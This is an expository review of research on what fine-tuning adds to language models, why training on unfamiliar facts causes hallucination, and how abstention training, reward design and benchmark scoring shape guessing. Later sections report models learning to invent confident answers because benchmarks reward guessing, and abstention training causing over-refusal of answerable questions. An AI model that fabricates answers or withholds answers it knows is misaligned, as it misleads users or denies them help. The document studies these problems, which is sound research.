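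Olmo3-7B needed pretraining to do well on GSM8K. The best program for the pretrained model reached 67.6%, while the best for a copy with random weights reached 1.1%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Part of this change may just reflect training on the task, because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

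Program length has two limitations as a measure of what fine-tuning adds. It ignores computing time, so a short program could run reinforcement learning for weeks and still count as a small addition, however much the model learned from its own attempts. It is also a poor test of whether fine-tuning added a single fact, because a program can store "Edda Malmqvist was born in Växjö" in a few dozen bytes whether or not the model's weights already contain it.

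### Can post-training add skills?

Raghavendra and colleagues make the case that it can. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

If b were 4, accuracy would double with sixteen times as many examples. A power law for accuracy must stop holding before accuracy reaches 100%, but the models were still improving at the largest dataset sizes, which ranged from 2,700 to 15,000 examples. The researchers also sorted the wrong answers to maths and multi-step questions by type of error, and found that formatting improved little after the first 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling.

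Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis does not require performance to level off after a few examples, since a higher target can need a longer program. Their own figures support both sides, because a short program brought out most of the skill but the last part took a much longer one. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with 545 bytes, but needed about 151 kilobytes, over 270 times as much, to reach 78.4%.

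Lambert agrees that post-training brings out much of what a base model can already do, and compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which a team settles at the start of the year before spending the season improving the systems around it. The developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score on a set of benchmarks from 35 to 48, mainly by changing the post-training. But Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, and the model then does better on other reasoning tests too. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, used only about 5% of its computing power for post-training. That share has since grown, and Lambert expects the view that post-training only brings out existing abilities to hold mainly for lighter training.

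The type of training does not show whether fine-tuning added something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good example responses can teach behaviour that a model would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what the base model could already do. Reinforcement learning can reward a solution only if the model happens to generate it, which suggests amplification. However, each update changes what the model is likely to try next, so many small steps could lead to solutions that the base model would practically never produce. More computing power and higher scores are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to sample the base model many times, and even then a rare success may be luck, as with WeaklyKnown facts.

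### When does fine-tuning add a usable fact?

Practice can improve a model's arithmetic, but if the weights don't contain where Edda Malmqvist was born, the training data has to supply that fact. Fine-tuning can add facts this way, so the hypothesis, taken literally, is false for facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended, such as Miley Cyrus having Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Fine-tuning on questions about the events raised the base model's accuracy on those same questions from 8% to 65%. On questions that required using the facts, such as who that artist's father is, accuracy rose only from 12% to 37%.

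Varied training examples can narrow this gap between stating a fact and using it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They compared training repeatedly on the same statement in two formats with training on 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

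The test used new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion (no, the cold would melt it), while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. After training on the repeated statement, lenient accuracy was 26–28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy, so the models could often state a fact without being able to use it. After training on varied examples, the difference was only 3–4 points.

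A set of 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it still reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the varied examples did not help only because they included worked consequences. Repeating the single statement more often did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

Variety in the training examples also affected how long a model could recall facts. The researchers taught a model twenty facts one after another and then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46% after training on varied examples. Further tests showed that recall depended on how the model had learned the later facts, not on how it had learned the fact being tested. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept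 69% of the log probability it had gained from training. The model may have kept the fact but lost the ability to retrieve it, or it may have kept only a memory of the wording.

These were small models, and most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, but variety also helps with real facts and more text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia pages behind a set of obscure questions. The base model answered 7% correctly. Training on repeated copies of the pages raised this to 16%, on paraphrases to 26%, and on generated questions and answers to 48%. When a model generated its own study strategies for each page, such as making timelines and linking related facts, training on the resulting text raised accuracy to 63%. Each generated dataset contained about 4 billion words. Instruction data that mentions an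 obscure painter once, in one wording, lacks this variety, though it can still teach the model the form of the answer.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, using 40,000 generated documents for each claim. The model then used such claims in indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For the same number of documents, using more document types barely changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

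Facts learned in fine-tuning are especially hard for a model to use as an intermediate step. A model might learn that Malmqvist was born in Växjö and already know that Växjö is in the province of Småland, yet fail to name the province where she was born. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in six models. They recalled at least 97% of the facts they had learned in fine-tuning but answered only 5–18% of questions that chained two of those facts.

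Some of these failures occur because two-step questions are hard to answer without writing out the first step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) therefore compared new facts with facts from the model's earlier training. Three models answered 51–54% of two-step questions correctly when both facts came from earlier training, but about 30% when fine-tuning had replaced the first fact. Shi traced the difference to the network's middle layers, from which the second step takes the intermediate answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the representation there was still closer to the old answer than to the new one in most cases. Extra training that corrected this representation raised accuracy to 62–71%.

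How far a model generalises a new fact also depends on how pretraining has organised related knowledge. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule. For example, every European place had a crab as its emblem, and every Asian place had a zebra. They then tested whether a model that had learned that Paris has a crab would also give one to Munich. Across 70 kinds of relation and 11 models, models extended the labels to new cases best when a simple probe could read the underlying category, here the continent, from their activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and this generalisation was 0.87–0.92. It was still 0.70–0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the category and for three other factors, so a fact that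 a model can state reliably may still be of little help in learning new ones.

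## Why does training on unfamiliar facts make a model less accurate?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but the model may then get other questions wrong, including some it used to answer reliably. Before anyone had measured this kind of problem, researchers expected that examples with unfamiliar answers would teach the model to guess. Later experiments found evidence of another cause, in which new facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them.

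### The behaviour-cloning argument

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, which means training a system to copy a demonstrator. The demonstrator and the model know different things, and this causes problems whether the demonstrator knows more than the model or less.

Suppose an annotator who has read the parish history writes the training example "Edda Malmqvist was born in Växjö." The base model hasn't learned that fact, but it can still learn to copy the plain, assured sentence. When a user later asks about another obscure illustrator, the model picks a plausible town and states it in the same tone. If the annotator instead writes "I don't know" in reply to a question that the base model can answer, the example trains the model to withhold facts it has learned.

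John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from it. Training on a question about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to output a fact from the graph. But if *Solo* is missing from the graph, training on a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film teaches the model to produce a title anyway. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they know less than ChatGPT.

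Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that the harm depends on what the model learns from an unfamiliar fact. Memorising one question with its answer is harmless but not very useful. Developers want the model to generalise to new questions, but generalising from such examples means making up answers. Goldberg concluded that models need reinforcement learning for factual questions because it gives invented answers low scores.

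One reader of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually updates all the weights, so it should add the missing fact just as pretraining would. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, supervised fine-tuning had reduced hallucination, and models trained with reinforcement learning hallucinated more than those trained without it.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction on a small scale. They had LLaMA 7B answer trivia questions, replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the same model on the result. They then fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA 7B on data made in the same way from the answers of the larger LLaMA 13B. Averaged over five epochs (passes through the training data), the results on 17,524 new questions were:

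| Source of the training answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the model itself) | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers more than doubled, as Schulman predicted, but right answers rose by the same number. In total, the model answered about 1,570 more questions. The larger model's data also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which could have made the small model abstain less even without any mismatch in knowledge.

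### The first controlled test

Gekhman and colleagues isolated the effect of unfamiliar answers by using their SliCK categories to build training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They fine-tuned all the weights of PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs. The test questions were about people, places and works that were not in the training sets, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

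The model learned the Known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5–10 epochs, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. To check the cause, the researchers removed the Unknown examples without replacing them. This barely changed peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline.

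They summarised the relationship in a regression:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is Known and half is Unknown, and after a few epochs the model has learned 80% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half. Then K is 0.40 and U is 0.05, and the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 2.9 − 0.4 = 39.4%. Once the model has learned every example, K and U are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

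The measured accuracy for this mixture was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end, so the formula correctly predicts a decline but gives figures a few points too low. It also can't establish the cause of the decline by itself, because U rises with the length of training. The experiment that removed the Unknown examples is better evidence of the cause.

Overall accuracy understates the damage, since a third of the test questions were Unknown and the model could hardly do worse on them. The results for facts that the base model did know are more striking:

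| Training examples | HighlyKnown facts, at the peak | HighlyKnown facts, after 50 epochs | MaybeKnown facts, at the peak | MaybeKnown facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7% | 98.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4% | 97.5% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0% | 73.5% | 59.2% | 55.8% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 36.6% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every set of examples. WeaklyKnown facts did less damage, and MaybeKnown facts made the best training data overall.

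Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the kinds the model had trained on. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew. When they replaced the Unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% from its peak to the end of training.

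Both findings fit the behaviour-cloning argument, but they don't prove it. They could also occur if storing new facts damages old ones. That damage could extend to other kinds of questions, and training the model to answer "I don't know" would prevent it by giving the model nothing new to store. The researchers also point out that a model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may have lost the fact, or may still have it but fail to use it.

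### Guessing, crowding or interference?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They first repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. It fell by 11–12 points in two models with 7–8 billion parameters, and in every model it fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones.

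The researchers compared three explanations:

- **Cloned behaviour.** The model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact. The damage should then be similar for any kind of unknown fact.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts take up space and push out old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly.
- **Interference.** Learning a new fact changes how the model handles similar names. The damage should then fall mainly on facts that resemble the new ones.

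To tell these apart, they taught the model which country various invented places are in. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question format and the countries were the same for both kinds of name.

The model learned all the new facts in every case. It lost 39 points of accuracy on real places when trained on a million invented names, but 0–4 points when trained on identifiers, at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Neither limited capacity nor cloned behaviour easily explains this difference. A million facts about identifiers should also take up space, and both sets trained the model to give answers it had no basis for.

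The researchers then made the identifiers and names less distinct by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities (1 means that two representations point in the same direction). They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each type.

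| Type of new name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more closely the base model's representations of the new names resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot. The model's representations of real places also shifted during training, by about 5% in the first epoch with either identifiers or invented names. After that, the shift stayed at about 5% with identifiers but grew to about 11% with invented names.

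### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a single matrix that links names to answers. Each name has a key, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The matrix turns this key into a score for every possible answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Training on a new fact changes the matrix, which also changes the scores for old names:

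change in an answer's score for an old name = learning rate × push from the new fact × overlap of the two keys

Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Bergadena by 0.10. If Milan's key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.7, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 0.07. If the fact were about an identifier whose key overlaps Milan's by only 0.05, the score for Milan would rise by 0.005. One such change rarely matters, but thousands can add up until Greece, or some other country, scores higher than Italy for Milan.

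New facts push towards different countries, so their effects partly cancel out. The typical disturbance therefore grows with the square root of S, which is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old name. The chance of forgetting depends on how this disturbance compares with the old fact's margin, the lead that the right answer had over its closest rival before fine-tuning:

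chance of forgetting rises with (learning rate × √(S ÷ d)) ÷ margin

Here d is the number of dimensions in a key. A small margin would explain why MaybeKnown facts suffered more.

The formula gives the wrong prediction with the similarities in the table. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would make S at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, S can't exceed 10,000 even if every overlap is perfect. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while the names lowered it by about 10. Cosine similarity probably includes features that nearly all inputs share, so the overlap that causes interference may be much smaller for identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it does this correctly when the number of facts is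 the same.

### Preventing the damage

A developer who wants to teach a model a format but not new facts can use selective freezing, which keeps some of the weights fixed. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research has linked the feed-forward part to stored facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part at a time.

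| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, without Unknown examples | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, and the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. It isn't clear how well this works in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that attention-only training wasn't enough for the 7–8 billion parameter models and that they had to train only a single attention matrix, which conflicts with their results for the smaller model.

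Self-distillation is an option when the new facts matter. The researchers trained the model for one epoch on Known examples and froze a copy of it. They then trained on all the examples with an extra penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities:

loss = usual penalty for the next token + λ × difference from the frozen copy's probabilities

With λ set to 1, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts and still got 90.8% of the old ones right, about 2 points below the peak. With methods that limit changes to the weights, it got only 80–83% of the old facts right. These methods restrict harmless changes as well as harmful ones, whereas self-distillation acts on the answer scores, where interference causes harm. In the experiment with invented names, applying the penalty to just the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probabilities was enough, but applying it to 76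 random tokens didn't help.

These tests used short questions, so the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They measured accuracy on 229 facts that the base model knew well and had another model judge the quality of responses to 200 instructions.

| Training | Facts right after five epochs | Responses preferred to the reference, after four epochs |
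|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The benefit is less clear here. After standard fine-tuning, the model got only about six fewer facts right than the base model. Its accuracy had been 86.9% after three epochs, higher than the final result of either remedy, so stopping earlier would have preserved the facts just as well. The difference in preferred responses between self-distillation and standard fine-tuning is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

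### How the damage spreads between tasks

SliCK can only estimate what a model knows. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had more control over this because they invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people, and the other 1,000 remained Unknown. Half of the 2,000 supplied Known examples for fine-tuning, and the other half appeared only in the test.

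When the fine-tuning questions about birth years used Unknown people and all the other questions used Known ones, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Whichever attribute had the Unknown examples lost more than half its accuracy, while the others lost little. A small set of Unknown examples did much more harm when the training data included no Known examples of the same attribute.

The damage appeared after a single epoch, even in a model with 32 billion parameters, so early stopping may not always prevent it. The invented facts were probably more fragile than facts that appear all over the web. But in a similar experiment with real facts, accuracy on the affected kind of question fell by a relative 37% after three epochs.

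Dang and colleagues also tested questions that require reasoning, such as the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death. After training on this task with Unknown people, the model's accuracy on it fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. Damage from one reasoning task spread more to simple factual questions than to other reasoning tasks, apparently because the wording was more similar. To check this, the researchers rewrote each reasoning question in several ways:

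| Test question | Example | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number? | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | Is Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number? | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an even number? | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | Can Hakam Cheng's year of birth be classified as an odd value? (shortened) | 6.7% |

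Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Name overlap, which Kaplan and colleagues studied, can't explain this difference because every version used the same kind of names. Training on unfamiliar facts therefore seems to reduce accuracy on questions that resemble the new examples in either names or wording.

Training on Unknown people made the model attend less to the person's name when producing an answer. A model that makes less use of the name will tend to give an answer that fits the question but not the person. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to the original, the model lost less accuracy, so the change in attention probably contributes to the loss.

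They also found a way to recover much of the lost accuracy. They trained the model on Unknown facts first and then on Known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on Known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. The final examples were about different people from those in the test, so training on them could not have retaught the model the test answers. Most of the facts must have remained in the weights, and the model had only stopped using them properly.

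### Does fine-tuning also teach guessing?

Kaplan and colleagues make a strong case that interference causes a model to lose facts it knew well. But they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. This excludes questions like the one about Malmqvist, whose answer the model never knew, and Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with those. A model could still place Milan in Italy and yet learn to invent birthplaces. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal the invention either, because "I don't know" and a wrong guess both count as zero.

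A narrower kind of cloned behaviour could also explain the results of the comparison between names and identifiers. A model trained on identifiers may learn to name an arbitrary country only when it sees an identifier, while one trained on invented names learns to do so for anything that looks like a place name. Guessing that spreads to similar-looking inputs would produce much the same pattern as interference.

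Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide evidence closer to Schulman's concern. They took 3,468 ordinary instruction examples and split each response into separate claims. They asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. They kept the claim if the answers supported it for at least two questions and contradicted it for no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims passed. Another model then rewrote each response without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

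They fine-tuned the base model on the result and asked it for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. They also tried an older method, which removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability. The numbers of false claims below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Training responses | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | False claims (approximate) | Share supported |
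|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Removing the claims that the model couldn't recall from the training data cut the model's false claims by more than three quarters, but also halved its true ones. The refusals are hard to interpret, because the rewritten training data could contain refusals for the model to copy. The older method gives a cleaner comparison, since it cut false claims by about a third with almost no change in the number of true claims or refusals. The model therefore became more accurate without answering fewer requests.

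Some of those false claims may have replaced facts that the model knew before fine-tuning, so interference could explain part of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since standard training on over four times as many Alpaca examples lowered a smaller model's accuracy on facts it knew well by only a few points. The original responses probably also taught the model to fill a biography with details it had never learned.

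## What does a model say when it does not know the answer?

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a fine-tuned model has a fallback response for unfamiliar questions, and that the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data determine what the fallback is. The model will make up confident answers if those examples contain confident answers, and abstain if they contain "I don't know".

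### The fallback response

A familiar example is easy to learn because the base model already connects the question with the answer. An unfamiliar example has no such connection to build on, so the model learns its answer slowly, as Gekhman and colleagues observed. But the model can lower the penalty sooner by learning which responses are common among unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this kind an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as:

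P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

P is a probability distribution over responses, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or the rule for rewarding answers that the training procedure supplies for example i. The formula doesn't include the questions, so P_unf is the distribution of responses that would give the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar examples if the model had to use the same distribution for every question.

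In supervised fine-tuning, this distribution matches the frequencies of the target answers. Suppose the target is B in half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples and C in the other half. A model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 receives an average penalty of 1.39. Giving B and C 0.5 each lowers the penalty to 0.69, the minimum for a model that does not know the answers.

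Kang and colleagues ran this test with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. They measured a question's familiarity by the probability the base model gave to the right letter. They fine-tuned one copy on examples whose targets were spread evenly over the four letters. For a second copy, they kept the even spread in the familiar examples but made half the targets in the unfamiliar ones B and the other half C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second copy's moved towards 50% each for B and C. Interference between stored facts cannot easily explain why the second copy's probabilities gathered on those two letters.

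The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and used the number of wrong ones to measure unfamiliarity. A copy of the model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar, and still answered most familiar questions correctly.

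A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned to questions at random. It also abstained, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. A model therefore learns when to abstain only if the "I don't know" targets are on questions that this particular model can't answer.

The fallback probably depends more on the question outside multiple-choice tests. The letters A to D give no clue about which answer is right, whereas the name Malmqvist suggests a birthplace in Sweden. A model that answers "Uppsala" has used some information from the question, since a guess that ignored it would be the most common birthplace in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real questions are only partly unfamiliar.

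### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the fallback depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave the model +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining earned 0, answering was better only if its expected reward, 5p − 3, was above 0, so the probability p of being correct had to exceed 0.6. When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was always at least as good as abstaining. A random choice among four letters has an expected reward of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the penalty for abstaining increasingly guessed, while those trained without it increasingly abstained.

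Ordinary test scoring encourages guessing in the same way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric an abstention may still score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering pays when:

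p > L ÷ (1 + L)

Dividing the rewards in the +2, −3 and 0 scheme by two gives an L of 1.5 and leaves the threshold at 0.6. The threshold rises to 0.75 when L is 3 and to 0.9 when L is 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0.

Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between data, methods and versions of a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this could discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. They also added a check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from the scores they report.

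| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two thirds of the other models'. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The study doesn't show how often developers have rejected a safeguard for this reason.

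When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the check, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question. A model told to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right still needs a good estimate of that likelihood to follow the instruction.

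### Training a model to abstain

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes a way to match the training examples to what the model knows. The developer has the model answer the training questions and grades its answers. In the version used in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the developer then sets a refusal such as "I don't know" as the target for each question the model got wrong, and runs supervised fine-tuning as usual. The later paper also extends the method to models that can consult retrieved documents, where the target is a refusal only if the system as a whole lacks the answer.

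*R-Tuning* tested base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Models trained with its method declined some questions and were much more accurate on the ones they answered than models with ordinary fine-tuning, which answered everything. The base models were also accurate on the questions that the trained models answered, so the trained models were mostly selecting questions whose answers they had already learned in pretraining.

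However, a model can become more accurate on the questions it chooses to answer while withholding many right answers. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After abstention training, it answers only 45 and gets 42 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 60% to 93%, but it now withholds 18 right answers along with 37 wrong ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, the training is worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 18 ÷ 37, or about half a point.

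Over-refusal means withholding answers that the model could have given correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of it to conflicting labels. *R-Tuning* asks the model each question only once, so a fact that the model recalls in half of its attempts has an even chance of receiving "I don't know" as its target. Of two questions that look almost the same to the model, one can then have an answer as its target and the other a refusal. Training on such pairs leads the model to treat known questions as unknown. A variant that changed a question's target to a refusal only when its score fell below a cut-off still produced significant over-refusal.

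The labels can also become outdated during training. They record what the model could answer beforehand, but fine-tuning may make some stored facts easier to retrieve and damage others.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it rewards the model's current attempts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to training that checks answers automatically. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.3, answering earns more on average only when the chance of being right is above 30%. If the abstention reward is close to 1, abstaining earns more on almost any difficult question. The paper reports that moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Supervised training on abstention beforehand could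 help models decline more of the questions they should, but only when applied carefully.

### Long answers

When a model is asked for a biography and knows half of the facts, it should give those facts and leave out the rest rather than just say "I don't know." Writing examples of such responses for each model takes a lot of work, so Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning. Their reward model estimated how many true and false claims a response contained, and the reward was +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one.

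The reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so it also has a fallback for unfamiliar inputs. If its training data includes many true statements that it can't verify, it learns to give high rewards to unfamiliar statements, and the model it trains then learns to invent more of them. In experiments on short questions, reward models learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct when the unfamiliar examples in their training data were all correct, and as incorrect when those examples were all incorrect.

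To get a reward model that errs toward low rewards, they trained it on responses from Llama 2 7B, the base model they built it from. Llama's responses on subjects it doesn't know are mostly false, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar subjects with low rewards. They compared this "conservative" reward model with a standard one trained on responses from GPT-3.5.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
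|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model led to far fewer false facts than training with the standard one, and about as many true facts. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it described a series of short films with puppets, which is vaguer and much closer to the truth.

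The fallback may not explain the whole difference. During reinforcement learning, both reward models scored responses from a version of Llama, but the conservative one had been trained on Llama's responses and the standard one on GPT-3.5's. The conservative reward model may have been more accurate partly because its training data resembled the responses it scored.

### Signals for familiar names

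A model can abstain based on familiarity only if something inside it distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a signal in the base model using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many simpler components, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these components indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film.

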